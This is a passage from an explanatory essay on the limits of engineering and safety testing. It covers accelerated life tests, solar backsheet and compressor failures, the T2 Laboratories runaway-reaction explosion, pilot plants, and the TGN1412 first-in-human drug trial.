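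He concludes that nobody can objectively know the probability of a meltdown, and that it is probably higher than official assessments predict. The historical estimates he quotes give the second claim some direct support, because they put the rate at one serious meltdown in every 1,300 to 3,600 reactor-years, far higher than the assessments implied. The first claim goes a little too far, because the same estimates give a rough figure for reactors as a group, even if the record cannot confirm a very low one for a particular new design. A company that built hundreds of identical reactors could also gain some of aviation's advantages, although it would need decades of operation, and its worst failures would do far more harm than the loss of an aircraft.

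### Where imperfect tests are good enough

Other scholars of engineering think this kind of doubt about tests is overdone. Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer and historian, argued that engineers want useful results more than perfect truth, and that philosophical problems about what a test represents rarely stop them from getting those results. Constant, whose idea of recursive practice Downer borrows, similarly argued that "most of our stuff works most of the time." Downer accepts this for most technology, and gives pocket computers and rockets that land themselves on barges as examples of what engineers have built despite the limits of their tests.

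Who is right therefore depends on how rarely a device must fail. Butler and Finelli call a failure rate above one in a thousand hours low reliability, a rate between that and one in ten million hours moderate, and anything lower ultrareliable. Suppose a company runs 100 copies of a device day and night for a year without a failure. Those roughly 876,000 hours support a claim that the device fails less than once in about 290,000 hours. That is more than enough for a washing machine, or for a part whose failure a pilot can easily handle, and Vincenti and Constant are right that a few imperfections in the test will not matter much.

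To support a claim of one failure in a billion hours, the company would need about 3,400 times as much testing. The tests would also have to include conditions that occur perhaps once in hundreds of millions of hours, which its engineers may never have seen or imagined. With each extra nine in a reliability figure such as 99.99%, the important conditions become about ten times rarer. Direct testing becomes impractical for most complex machines somewhere beyond one failure in a million hours. Confidence then has to come from service experience with very similar designs or from an argument that nobody can fully check by experiment.

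## Accelerated life tests and the ageing they miss

Engineers who cannot run a longer test can try to make each hour of testing represent more than an hour of use. *A Review of Accelerated Test Models* (Escobar and Meeker, 2006) gives the example of a communications satellite whose builders have eight months to test components that must work for 10 or 15 years. Each month of testing has to stand for roughly 15 to 22 months in orbit.

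The simplest method is to use the product more often. In a household that washes eight loads a week, one washing-machine bearing typically lasts 12 years. A test rig that washes 112 loads a week should wear it out in about ten months. Even this method can mislead. If a toaster can't cool between uses, heat builds up and it fails sooner than it would in a kitchen. Some photocopier parts, however, last for more copies when the machine prints faster. A washing machine also ages between washes, as its seals harden and its metal rusts, and ten months of nonstop running leaves out most of that time.

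A solar panel or a refrigerator is already in use nearly all the time, so engineers have to speed up the ageing itself, usually with heat.

### How heat compresses time

Materials age largely through chemical reactions. Molecules react only if they have enough energy, and the share that do rises steeply with temperature. Svante Arrhenius described the relationship in the late 1800s:

R = A × exp(−Ea / kT)

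Here R is the rate of the reaction and A is a constant for that reaction. Ea is the activation energy, roughly the least energy the reaction needs, in electronvolts (eV). Boltzmann's constant, k, is 8.617 × 10⁻⁵ eV per kelvin, and T is the absolute temperature in kelvin, which is degrees Celsius plus 273.15. Dividing the rate in the test by the rate in ordinary use cancels A and gives the acceleration factor:

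AF = exp[(Ea/k)(1/T_use − 1/T_test)]

Suppose a chip runs at 55 °C in use (328.15 K) and at 125 °C in the test (398.15 K), and that it fails through a reaction with an activation energy of 0.7 eV. Then Ea/k is about 8,123, the difference between 1/328.15 and 1/398.15 is 0.000536, and their product is 4.35. The exponential of 4.35 is about 78, so 1,000 hours of testing are equivalent to about 78,000 hours of use, or nearly nine years. The result depends heavily on the activation energy.

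| Activation energy | Acceleration factor, 55 °C to 125 °C | Use represented by 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 eV | 6.5 | about 9 months |
| 0.5 eV | 22 | 2.6 years |
| 0.7 eV | 78 | 8.9 years |
| 0.9 eV | 269 | 31 years |

Most products can fail in more than one way, so a single test simulates a different length of use for each failure mode. The test can even change the order in which the failures appear. Suppose a device has one failure mode with an activation energy of 0.7 eV that would destroy it after 20 years of use, and another at 0.3 eV that would destroy it after three. In the oven, the 20-year failure appears after about 2,260 hours and the three-year failure after about 4,070. Engineers who stop the test at the first failure will conclude that the device lasts 20 years, when it will fail after three years of normal use.

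Making the test hotter widens the gap. According to Texas Instruments' *Semiconductor Quality and Reliability*, the default test set by JEDEC, the chip industry's standards body, is 1,000 hours at 125 °C, but most modern chips get 300 hours at 150 °C. Analog Devices' *Details of Reliability Calculations* assumes an activation energy of 0.7 eV. By its acceleration factors, the two tests are equivalent, because the hotter one speeds up ageing 258 times and the cooler one 77 times. But for a failure mode with an activation energy of 0.3 eV, the hotter, shorter test covers only about four and a half months of use, half as much as the longer one.

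Analog Devices multiplies the test hours by the acceleration factor and converts the result into a failure rate. When no chip fails, its formula reduces to the rule of three at 95% confidence. If 100 chips survive 1,000 hours at a factor of 78, they have accumulated 7.8 million equivalent hours, which supports a claim of less than one failure in 2.6 million hours, or about 300 years. But each chip has aged only about nine years, so the test would not detect a process that destroys every chip in its twelfth year.

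Engineers usually estimate the activation energy by testing at several temperatures. Escobar and Meeker describe a test of an electronic device meant to run at 10 °C, in which 14 of 15 units failed at 80 °C, 9 of 20 at 60 °C, 10 of 100 at 40 °C and none of 30 at 10 °C. Analysts fitted a line through the results and extended it down to 10 °C. The prediction for real use was therefore sound only if the line stayed straight where there were no failures to check it against. Small errors in the activation energy can also have a large effect on the prediction. For an adhesive-bonded part used at 50 °C and tested at 120 °C, past experience put the energy between 0.4 and 0.6 eV, so the acceleration factor could be anywhere from 13 to 46.

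Strictly, the formula describes a simple reaction. It also works for a complicated one if a single slow step controls the speed, but Escobar and Meeker say that in most applications nobody can fully verify this. They quote the reliability engineer Ralph Evans, who thought acceleration factors of 10 reasonable and called much larger ones "figments of the imagination". That is probably too strict for chip makers, who have decades of data on how silicon devices fail, but it is a sensible warning for anyone without such a record. Electronics Cooling (2017) gives the example of a memory chip with an activation energy of 1.13 eV, which researchers had concluded could run for ten years at 85 °C. The formula then implies a life of about a thousand years or more at 45 °C, but something else would presumably destroy the chip long before then.

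### Tests that look for weak points

In highly accelerated life tests (HALT), engineers raise temperature swings, vibration and other stresses well beyond normal until something breaks. They then find out why it broke and decide whether the same failure could happen in ordinary use. If it could, they change the design or the manufacturing process. Despite their name, these tests do not measure how long a product will last.

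Engineers cannot convert a HALT result into a lifetime in years, because the stresses are extreme and the product changes after each failure. HALT also depends on good judgement about which failures are realistic. Escobar and Meeker cite a company that spent heavily to remove a failure mode that would never have occurred in use. Dismissing a real weakness as an effect of the harsh test is likely to be a worse mistake.

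The two kinds of test work well together. *Reliability Assessment by Use-Rate Acceleration* (Doganaksoy, Hahn and Meeker, 2007) describes engineers who ran washing-machine motors far more often than a household would, and also subjected components and a few prototypes to temperature cycling, vibration and excess voltage. The engineers traced four failures to a manufacturing defect, and took apart all the failed motors and some that were still running, because a part can be badly worn before it stops working.

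Some faults also appear only under a combination of stresses. The test engineer Alexander Porter describes valves that failed only when a particular level of vibration coincided with a temperature between −20 and −30 °C. They would have passed a vibration test at room temperature or a test at −40 °C. Six stresses at three levels each give 729 combinations, too many to try one by one, so Porter recommends applying all the stresses at once and varying them at random.

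### Solar panels that passed their tests

The rear of most solar panels is covered by a backsheet, a layered plastic film that insulates the panel electrically and protects it from the weather. The "AAA" backsheet was one of the first made by extruding together layers of polyamide, a family of plastics that includes nylon. Panels that used it passed the standard tests, but many of their backsheets cracked early in service. In *Evaluation of surface crack formation in photovoltaic backsheets using fragmentation and finite element simulations*, Mitterhofer, Kempe and Gu list backsheet cracking among the most common kinds of deterioration in the field and explain that cracks can reduce both the insulation and the weather protection.

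Standard tests applied one or two stresses at a time. In the damp-heat test, for example, a panel spends 1,000 hours at 85 °C and 85% relative humidity, without sunlight. Other tests use ultraviolet light, temperature cycles or mechanical load. None of these harsh tests reproduces conditions on a roof, where sun, heat, moisture and movement act together on the same plastic for years.

*Casting light on backsheet degradation* (pv magazine, 2020) reports that researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology examined cracked backsheets from solar panels used in the field. The cracks ran in straight lines along the gaps between cells, and the inner layers of the film had stiffened. Chemicals from the transparent plastic around the cells had migrated into the backsheet and sped up its decay.

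These findings suggest why separate tests missed the problem. A new backsheet is flexible enough to stretch and bend under load without cracking. Sunlight, heat, moisture and the migrating chemicals gradually make it brittle, but a brittle sheet may stay in one piece if nothing pulls on it. On a roof, the panel's materials expand and contract by different amounts each day, and wind bends the whole panel. The sheet cracks once it is too stiff to accommodate this movement. Panels can therefore pass a load test when new and a heat test when unloaded.

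The US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL) developed a test that exposes panels to light, heat, moisture and mechanical load together. *Advancing reliability assessments of photovoltaic modules and materials using combined-accelerated stress testing* (Owen-Bellini, Hacke and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method. It reproduced the cracking in polyamide backsheets and in backsheets made of another plastic, polyvinylidene fluoride (PVDF).

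Enough stress will crack almost any plastic, so the researchers also checked whether the material had aged in the same way as it does outdoors. *Correlation of Advanced Accelerated Stress Testing with Polyamide-Based Photovoltaic Backsheet Field-Failures* (2019) compared samples under the microscope and with infrared light, which reveals changes in chemical bonds. The combined test produced changes closer to those in the field than other tests did. *Towards validation of combined-accelerated stress testing through failure analysis of polyamide-based photovoltaic backsheets* (Owen-Bellini, Moffitt and colleagues, 2021) found the same chemical and structural changes in panels aged in the laboratory and outdoors.

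This is good evidence that the test represents real ageing of these materials. It is weaker evidence that the test would have caught the problem in advance, since the researchers already knew which failure they wanted to reproduce. Using the method on a material before it goes on sale is a fairer trial, and *Failure Analysis of a New Polyamide-Based Fluoropolymer-Free Backsheet After Combined-Accelerated Stress Testing* describes its later use on a newer polyamide backsheet. Combined test results are also hard to convert into years of use, because each stress speeds up each reaction by a different amount.

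Applying stresses in sequence can work too, if the sequence is long enough. PVEL's *Accelerated Testing Reproducing Backsheet Field Observations* reports a series of tests lasting about nine months. None of the four types of backsheet tested cracked after the first or second exposure to ultraviolet light, but the PVDF one cracked after the third, much as PVDF backsheets had in the field.

### A refrigerator compressor and a 70-year battery

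In the early 1980s General Electric (GE) was losing refrigerator market share and designed a cheaper compressor, the pump that drives the cooling circuit. The new compressor used a rotary mechanism, which GE already made for air conditioners, instead of the older piston design. Priest and Sanchez, evidently describing the same project, write that the company had never made the powder-metal parts the compressor needed and wanted the new refrigerator as soon as possible.

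*Reliability Data Analysis Experiences* (Meeker, 2016) summarises what happened. GE designed and tested the compressor and began production between 1983 and 1986. It stopped the accelerated test after one year because nothing had failed. By 1987 more than a million of the compressors were in service. The first one failed after a year and a half, and virtually all would eventually have failed early. GE replaced every one it could find, at a cost of more than $450 million. As late as March 1989, Magaziner and Patinkin presented the project in the *Harvard Business Review* as evidence that investment could keep jobs and profits in the United States.

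A larger sample would not necessarily have helped GE. If a part wears out at a similar age in every unit, a test that ends before that age will produce no failures, whether it includes ten compressors or a thousand. The engineers needed either a longer test or a way to measure wear in compressors that were still running. The record from air conditioners was also a poor substitute, because most air conditioners are idle for much of the year, while refrigerators are used year-round.

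AT&T had made a similar mistake a decade earlier. In 1972 it introduced a radically new lead-acid battery for telephone equipment, and an accelerated test predicted a life of 70 years. The company installed hundreds of thousands during the 1970s. Problems began in 1978, and AT&T had to replace a large proportion of them.

Ageing can also make a device more dangerous instead of just useless. Doganaksoy, Meeker and Hahn (2021), in *Achieving Product Reliability*, describe Takata's airbag inflators, which led US regulators to recall 28 million vehicles in 2015. Over the years, moisture got into the metal canisters and made the propellant more explosive, so some inflators burst when the airbag deployed. Older inflators and those in hot, humid regions were up to ten times more likely to rupture. Old inflators would have passed a life test that checked only whether they still fired.

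### How the extrapolation goes wrong

Meeker and Escobar warned in *Pitfalls of accelerated testing* (1998) that every such test extrapolates from harsh conditions to ordinary ones, and that the serious errors arise in this extrapolation. *More Pitfalls of Accelerated Tests* (2013), by Meeker and his co-authors, described further pitfalls. The main errors closely match the cases above.

| Error | Example |
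|---|---|
| Too little information about when units fail | GE's compressor test, which ended without a failure |
| Extreme extrapolation | AT&T's prediction of 70 years for a new kind of battery |
| Overlooking how stresses interact | Separate tests of polyamide backsheets |
| Ignoring idle time | A washing machine that has no time to rust between loads |
| A failure mode that ordinary use would not cause | Light-emitting diodes tested at 130 °C |

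In the last of these, engineers tested diodes at six temperatures and two currents to estimate how quickly they would dim. At the highest temperature and current, a new failure mode appeared. When the engineers included those results in their calculation, they got physically impossible lifetimes for normal use, and the analysis made sense only when they left those results out. If the lifetimes had been wrong but plausible, the engineers might not have noticed the error.

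In a related analysis, statisticians added a term to let temperature and current affect each other, which made the equation fit the test data better. But when extended to the gentler conditions of ordinary use, the equation predicted that diodes would fail sooner than in the test. Escobar and Meeker therefore prefer simple equations with the right general shape. They also point out that test data can usually reveal only the most serious faults in an equation, and almost nothing about faults near the conditions of real use.

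Stress can also lengthen a product's life, as it did for the Comet's test section after the early overloads.

### Testing a material with no history

Tests that estimate lifetime work best when engineers already know how the product will fail. Escobar and Meeker write that such tests normally rely on known failure modes, along with physical theory or long experience of how stress affects them. For a new product, they say, engineers and scientists must predict every failure mode that could limit its life. The thin hazard catalogue is a problem here too, and for a wholly new material nobody has measured the activation energies either.

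HALT and combined-stress tests are more useful at this stage because they can reveal a weakness that nobody predicted. Engineers can then measure how the weakness responds to heat or moisture and design a life test for it. But a clean result means little, because the test covers only the stresses that engineers thought to include, and a slow reaction with a low activation energy may hardly have started by the time the test ends.

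Measuring gradual changes as well as counting failures also helps. The polyamide stiffened before it cracked, and a laboratory could have measured that as a warning. This works only if someone measures the right property, so engineers studying an unfamiliar material should probably measure its chemistry, strength, flexibility and electrical behaviour even without a particular reason for concern. Testing it beside an older material is useful too, although the material that lasts longer in a hot test can fail sooner at ordinary temperatures if heat speeds up their ageing by different amounts.

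With enough time, engineers can keep the acceleration modest. Doganaksoy and colleagues describe a typical case in which a manufacturer has three years to show that a product will last ten. A test that runs for all three years needs an acceleration factor of only about 3.3, well within Evans's limit. If management allows only six months, the factor rises to 20, and the engineers have to rely much more on an equation they cannot check.

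The remaining option is to let some units age in real use ahead of the others. GE could have sold a few thousand refrigerators and waited. The first failure would probably have taken longer to appear than it did among a million refrigerators, because a large fleet includes more unusually weak units. But nearly all the compressors were going to fail early, so even a small fleet would have revealed the fault eventually, and GE would have had far fewer to replace. GE would have lost sales by waiting, in a market where it was already losing ground. Solar panels are meant to last 25 years. If some were installed two years before the rest went on sale, a fault that appears in the third year would show up in them only about two years before it reached the others, and the manufacturer might already have sold millions more by then.

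## Pilot plants: the T2 Laboratories explosion and the problem of scale

Just as an accelerated test uses weeks of testing to predict years of use, a chemist runs a reaction in a flask to learn how it might behave in a factory vessel thousands of times larger. But a mixture that is safe in the flask can explode in the vessel, because a large body of liquid loses heat much more slowly.

### Why a large vessel overheats

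Many useful reactions give off heat. The amount of heat grows with the volume of the mixture, but cooling grows only with the surface area of the vessel, because the heat leaves through its walls.

T2 Laboratories, a small chemical company in Florida, developed a product in a one-litre reactor and then manufactured it in one that held 2,450 US gallons, or about 9,270 litres. If the two reactors had the same shape, the larger one would be about 21 times as long, wide and high. It would hold about 9,270 times as much liquid but have only about 441 times the wall area. Each litre would therefore have about one twenty-first as much wall through which to lose heat.

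A simple heat balance for one litre of the mixture shows why this matters:

C × dT/dt = q(T) − h × (A/V) × (T − Tc)

Here T is the temperature of the mixture, dT/dt is how fast it rises, C is the heat needed to warm one litre by one degree, and q(T) is the rate at which one litre produces heat. The last term is the rate of cooling, where h is the rate at which heat passes through each unit of wall area per degree of difference between the mixture and the coolant, A/V is the wall area per litre, and Tc is the temperature of the coolant. The temperature holds steady when heat production and cooling are equal.

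The rate of cooling rises in proportion to the temperature difference between the mixture and the coolant, but heat production follows the Arrhenius equation and grows roughly exponentially as the mixture warms. If heat production exceeds cooling, the mixture gets hotter, which speeds up the reaction and produces still more heat. This process, called thermal runaway, continues until the reactants run out or the vessel bursts.

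Suppose heat production doubles with every 10 °C rise in temperature, and the mixture in a one-litre flask settles at 2 °C above the coolant. In the table, one unit is the heat the flask loses per litre for each degree the mixture is above the coolant.

| Degrees above coolant | Heat produced per litre | Heat removed per litre, flask | Heat removed per litre, large vessel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7 | 0 | 0 |
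| 2 | 2.0 | 2 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 10 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 7.0 | 20 | 1.0 |
| 40 | 28 | 40 | 1.9 |
| 60 | 111 | 60 | 2.9 |

Between 2 °C and about 48 °C above the coolant, the flask loses heat faster than the reaction produces it, so a small disturbance dies away. In the large vessel, the reaction produces heat faster than the cooling removes it at every temperature. By the same calculation, this reaction would run away in any vessel of that shape larger than about 28 litres. A reaction that warmed the flask by only 0.3 °C, which a chemist could easily overlook, would still run away at 9,270 litres. Factories compensate with colder coolant or extra cooling pipes, but their designers have to know how much heat to expect.

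### T2 Laboratories

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009) describes how the company went from laboratory work to full-scale production. A chemist and a chemical engineer founded T2 in 1996 to blend solvents. Both had worked in the industry, but neither had experience with reactive processes. When a distributor asked them to make a gasoline additive, the chemist worked from old patents, which explain how to make a product but generally leave out the hazards.

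In 2000 and 2001 the chemist ran about 110 test batches in a one-litre glass reactor to develop the process and maximize its yield. The temperature never went above 193 °C, and the chemist saw no extreme heating. The glass reactor lost heat so easily that it needed no cooling and occasionally had to be heated.

T2 then built a full-scale plant around a second-hand reactor, and the Board's account mentions no pilot plant in between. One design consultant said T2 needed a HAZOP study, but the Board found no evidence that the company did one.

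The first full-scale batch, in January 2004, heated up unexpectedly during the first step. T2 adjusted the recipe and added cooling to that step. The reaction in Batch 5 went out of control, and Batch 10 also overheated, though less severely. The company changed the recipe in each of the first ten batches, so it never isolated the cause. After Batch 11, the engineer told investors that the plant had started up successfully. In July 2005, with Batch 42, T2 increased the batch size by a third. The Board found no record of a new analysis, although the extra material could release more energy in the same vessel.

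By December 2007 T2 was making three batches a week. On 19 December the temperature of Batch 175 kept rising when the operator should have been cooling it. At 1:23 pm the operator had a colleague phone the owners to report a cooling problem, and ten minutes later the reactor burst. The explosion killed four people, including one of the owners, and injured 32, most of them at neighbouring businesses. It threw debris up to a mile, and the Board estimated its force at 1,400 pounds of TNT.

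The Board concluded that insufficient cooling was the only credible cause, but could not determine which part had failed. Any one of several faults, such as a stuck valve or a blocked pipe, could have stopped the cooling water, and the operator had no backup supply within reach. Employees said that T2 ran the cooling system's parts until they broke.

### The reaction that the laboratory tests never reached

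After the explosion, the Board commissioned twelve laboratory tests of T2's recipe, using equipment that loses very little heat through its walls and so behaves more like a large vessel. In small sealed cells, the mixture gave off heat in two stages. The first, at about 177 °C, was the reaction T2 wanted. The second began above 199 °C and was far more violent, heating the mixture at up to 1,300 °C per minute and bursting the cells.

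T2's own tests had stopped about 6 °C below the temperature at which the second reaction began. In the factory, the first step normally ran about 22 °C below that temperature. If cooling failed, the first reaction only had to heat the mixture by that much to start the second.

The reactor had a rupture disk, a metal plate that bursts to release excess pressure. T2 had sized it for the gas produced in normal operation and set it to burst at 400 psi. The Board calculated that a disk of any size set at 400 psi would probably not have saved the reactor once the second reaction had begun. A disk set at 75 psi would probably have burst during the first reaction, and the liquid would have boiled off, taking heat and ingredients with it. If T2 had known about the second reaction, it could have prevented the disaster with a fairly cheap change.

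The Board's test cells held 116 millilitres, about a ninth as much as the chemist's glass reactor. A small test can therefore represent a large vessel quite well, as long as it keeps its heat in and goes beyond the planned temperature, so T2 could have found this hazard without a pilot plant.

### Why the successful batches did not show safety

T2 had completed 174 batches before the explosion. The early ones included a runaway and used different recipes and sizes, so the fairest count starts at Batch 42, when T2 increased the batch size, and covers 133 batches. Nobody can check whether all of these went normally, because the fire destroyed the later records. If they did, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 2.3% on the chance of an explosion per batch. At three batches a week, a plant at that limit would have about three and a half explosions a year.

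The larger problem is that those batches showed the reaction stayed under control while the cooling worked, but not what would happen if the cooling failed. More batches of the same kind would have added evidence about the reliability of the valves and pipes, but almost none about the second reaction.

The record was weaker evidence than it looked, even about the cooling, because the parts were wearing out. The reactor's drain valve had already failed at least once, and minerals from the boiling cooling water could build up inside the jacket around the vessel. The early scares may have made the staff more confident, since they had come to expect that the engineer could handle any future trouble. The relevant test was to cut off the cooling on purpose in a vessel small enough to burst safely, which the Board in effect did after the accident.

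### What a pilot plant measures

A pilot plant can reveal problems that neither a flask nor a small sealed cell will show, especially those that arise when several steps run together. Merrow (2024), in *The Successful Management of New Technology Projects*, describes its main product as information. Edward Merrow runs Independent Project Analysis, a consultancy that collects data on industrial projects. In his account, engineers need to know:

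- what the raw material contains, including contaminants
- how much heat and material enter and leave each step
- what temperature, pressure and time each step requires
- which products and by-products come out
- which materials the equipment has to be made of.

A single laboratory batch will miss the effects of recycling within a plant, such as the buildup of impurities. Suppose a factory sends 95% of its solvent back to the start after each pass, and each pass adds one unit of an impurity that leaves only with the other 5%. The solvent contains one unit after the first pass, 1.95 after the second and about 2.85 after the third. The level eventually approaches 1/(1 − 0.95), or 20 units, which may be enough to corrode a pipe or spoil a catalyst. It takes about 45 passes to reach 18 units, so a pilot plant has to include the recycling loop and run long enough for the impurity to build up.

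Processes that handle solids are hard to scale up for another reason. A small crusher may produce a completely different mix of particle sizes from a large one, so a pilot plant for processing ore may have to be a tenth of full size or more. Liquids and gases are more predictable, and Merrow mentions one process that went successfully from the laboratory bench to a factory 350,000 times larger, though only two of its steps were new.

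Merrow describes a company that planned to recycle a type of used plastic and skipped the pilot plant because the chemistry had worked very well in the laboratory with simulated waste. When the commercial project was already under way, the company discovered that real waste plastic also contained cigarette butts, dirt and chewing gum, and that its process could not handle one of the contaminants. It had to stop and build a pilot plant to find a solution. The company found the problem before full production, but it would probably have found it more cheaply by running a pilot plant first, provided the plant used real waste. Merrow notes that developers often feed their pilot plants laboratory-grade material.

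Other companies try to make up for missing data with larger equipment. Merrow describes a biofuel project that skipped the pilot plant to save time. Its engineers added a second reactor in case the first fouled, and extra catalyst in case contaminants deactivated some of it. Well into the detailed design, they still could not get the heat and material flows to balance, and they paused the project indefinitely.

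Pilot plants also often fail to provide the data. For chemical processes, Merrow compares fully integrated pilot plants, which include every step, with smaller units that include only the new steps.

| | Integrated pilot plant | Unit with only some steps |
|---|---|---|
| Median cost (2024 dollars) | $15 million | $8 million |
| Average time from planning through start-up | 29 months | 28 months |
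| Provided the essential data | 70% of the time | 40% of the time |

The partial unit costs about half as much but saves almost no time, and it is twice as likely to leave engineers without data they need.

Two other accidents investigated by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board show that an intermediate step is not enough if nobody uses it to look for hazards. Concept Sciences, in Pennsylvania, built a 10-gallon pilot plant but never systematically studied how its product could decompose. An explosion during its first full-sized batch in 1999 killed five people. MFG Chemical, in Georgia, ran three batches in a 30-gallon reactor before moving to a 4,000-gallon one in 2004. If two reactors of those sizes have the same shape, the larger has about a fifth as much cooling surface per litre. The company also changed the recipe for the full-sized batch, which overheated out of control and released a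 toxic cloud that sent 154 people to hospital. Like T2, MFG had focused its laboratory tests on getting a good yield and had missed a second reaction that gave off heat.

### How far pioneer plants missed their forecasts

Accident reports cover only plants that went badly wrong. *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants* (Merrow, Phillips and Myers, 1981), a study from the research organisation RAND, gives a broader view of first-of-a-kind plants. It uses data from 34 companies on 44 plants in the United States and Canada. The US Department of Energy paid for the study to find out how far to trust cost estimates for synthetic fuel.

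The study measured novelty in several ways. The most useful measure for costs was the share of the investment that went into technology nobody had used commercially. The most useful measures for output were the number of process steps new to commercial use and the share of the heat and material calculations based on data from earlier plants instead of theory.

The cost analysis covered 106 estimates for 40 plants. The researchers removed the effects of inflation, new regulations, changes in a plant's planned size or products, strikes and bad weather. Together, these factors explained only about a quarter of the average shortfall.

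| When the company made the estimate | Usual expectation, as a share of final cost | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest, during research | 60–140% | 49% |
| Before the basic design was complete | 70–130% | 62% |
| Once the basic design was complete | 80–120% | 78% |
| During detailed engineering | 90–110% | 83% |
| With engineering nearly finished | 95–105% | 93% |

The earliest estimates averaged less than half the final cost. Every class of estimate was too low on average, although planners had expected errors in both directions. The actual underestimates were probably larger, since the researchers left out estimates that managers had ordered their staff to reduce.

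Output also fell short of plans, which usually assumed that a plant would produce 85–95% of its design capacity after a start-up period. In months 7 to 12, the plants averaged 72%, and 22 of the 43 with usable data produced less than 85%. The nine plants with no new steps averaged 94%, and those with at least one averaged 66%.

Merrow and colleagues summarised the pattern in an equation:

Output (%) = 85.8 − 9.7N + 0.33B − 4.1W − 17.9S

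N is the number of new steps, and B is the percentage of heat and material calculations based on earlier plants. W rates the difficulty of handling waste during development from 0 to 5, and S is 1 for a plant that mainly processes solids and 0 otherwise. For a plant with two new steps, half its calculations based on earlier plants and a waste score of 2, the equation predicts about 75% of capacity if the plant mainly processes liquids or gases and 57% if it mainly processes solids.

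The equation explained 90% of the variation among the plants, but it would probably do worse on new ones. The researchers chose its four factors from a longer list because they fitted best, and 43 plants is a small sample for choosing factors this way. Engineers also rated the waste problems after the plants were running, when they already knew the results. But the comparison between plants with and without new steps does not depend on the equation, and the gap is large.

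Merrow and colleagues found no link between the type or size of a company's pilot facilities and how closely its plant matched its forecasts, though missing data limited the analysis. Pilot plants may still have helped, because some companies built them only as a last resort, presumably for their hardest projects. The researchers concluded that success at small scale did not prove a technology, and that a demonstration plant should use equipment of the same size as the commercial one.

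### Later findings

Merrow now has data on nearly 1,300 projects with some new technology. Each new step adds about 3.1% to the cost overrun, measured from the estimate the company used to approve the project. Companies raise their reserve for unexpected costs by only about 0.3% per new step. Merrow thinks the teams understand the risk but face political pressure to keep the reserve small.

In 1981, new combinations of proven steps did not help to explain poor output, but in the larger, later sample they did. Each new combination lowered output in the second half of the first year by 4.7% of the planned amount, even after allowing for new steps, and added half a month to start-up. Many project teams do not regard such combinations as new technology, so they are less likely to check how the steps will work together.

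Solids are still difficult to process. Each new step reduces output by about 2.6% of the planned amount in a plant that processes liquids and gases, and by nearly 8% in one that processes a uniform solid. With three new steps and a mixed solid such as ore or household waste, output in the second half-year is less than half the planned amount. Merrow's firm sells advice on such projects, which gives it an interest in stressing their risks, but the pattern agrees with the RAND results. Both data sets measure cost and output, so they show how often builders misjudge a new process but not how often the mistake is dangerous.

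Merrow and colleagues expected a second plant to work much better than the first, provided that its designers waited for the first to run, learned from it and did not add many new features. In their sample, construction took two years on average, and start-up another seven months. A company that designs its second plant during that time saves years but may build the same faults into both.

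## First trials in humans: TGN1412 and the stages of drug testing

Drug companies are not allowed to jump from the laboratory to full scale, as T2 did. A regulator must approve the first trial in people, and later decides from several rounds of trials whether the company can sell the drug. Few industries practise staged deployment so formally. The process failed in London in 2006, at the first human dose of the drug TGN1412.

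### What each stage can reveal

Testing starts with cells and animals. Researchers can raise an animal's dose until it falls ill and then examine every organ, and they can breed treated animals to look for birth defects, none of which they could do with people. But animals cannot report a headache or a low mood, and some harms depend on features of human biology that animals lack.

Human trials follow in three phases. The table uses typical trial sizes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and applies the rule of three to the case where nobody in the trial suffers a given harm.

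| Stage | People | Length | The harm's true rate is probably below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1, usually healthy volunteers | 20–100 | Several months | 3–14% |
| Phase 2, patients | Up to several hundred | Months to two years | 1%, with 300 people |
| Phase 3, patients | 300–3,000 | One to four years | 0.1–1% |
| After approval | Thousands to millions | Years | Depends on how many cases doctors report |

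The real limits are looser, because many trials give some participants a placebo, an inactive treatment for comparison.

Phase 1 shows how long a drug stays in the body and what dose people tolerate, and it reveals harms that are quick and common. In phase 2, researchers get a first idea of whether the drug helps patients and see its common side effects in them. Phase 3 is large enough for a fair comparison with a placebo or an existing treatment, and long enough for some slower harms to appear. The FDA has traditionally approved drugs based on at least two well-controlled trials, according to *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics*.

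Even phase 3 can miss a fairly frequent harm if the same harm is common among people who don't take the drug. Suppose 1,500 patients take a drug for a year, and 1% of them would have a heart attack anyway. The expected number of heart attacks is 15, or 20 if the drug raises the risk by a third. But chance alone commonly moves the count by about four in either direction, so nobody could be sure that the drug was to blame. Among a million users, the same drug would cause more than 3,000 extra heart attacks a year.

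### Six volunteers in one hour

TGN1412 was a monoclonal antibody, a laboratory-made protein that binds to a specific target. Its target was CD28, a receptor on T cells, the white blood cells that direct much of the immune response. T cells normally need signals through both CD28 and a second receptor to become active, but TGN1412 could activate them through CD28 alone. The German company TeGenero was developing it to treat leukaemia and chronic inflammatory diseases. In animals, it mainly increased the number of regulatory T cells, which restrain other immune cells, and caused no detectable harm.

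Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues (2006), the doctors who later treated the volunteers, give an hour-by-hour account in *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody*. Parexel, a contract research company, ran the trial in a unit at Northwick Park Hospital. From 8 am on 13 March 2006, its staff gave eight healthy men an infusion each, starting a new infusion every ten minutes. Six received TGN1412 and two received salt water.

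The first headaches came 50 to 90 minutes after infusion. Within 90 minutes all six men on the drug had signs of a cytokine storm, in which immune cells release large amounts of the signalling proteins that cause inflammation. Their blood pressure fell after about four hours. After twelve hours one man could not get enough oxygen, and doctors put him on a ventilator. Four hours later the hospital moved the other five into intensive care in case they deteriorated in the same way. All six needed dialysis, and two needed intensive organ support for 8 and 16 days, but all six survived.

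A longer gap between volunteers would have prevented most of this. No headache began until at least 50 minutes after an infusion, and by then the staff had started infusing the sixth man. If they had waited two hours after each infusion, the first man to receive the drug would have been visibly ill before anyone else received it. Blood tests would have been no use as a warning. By eight hours after infusion the men had lost about 97% of their lymphocytes, the group of white cells that includes T cells, but the samples had gone to an outside laboratory and the doctors did not have the results at the time.

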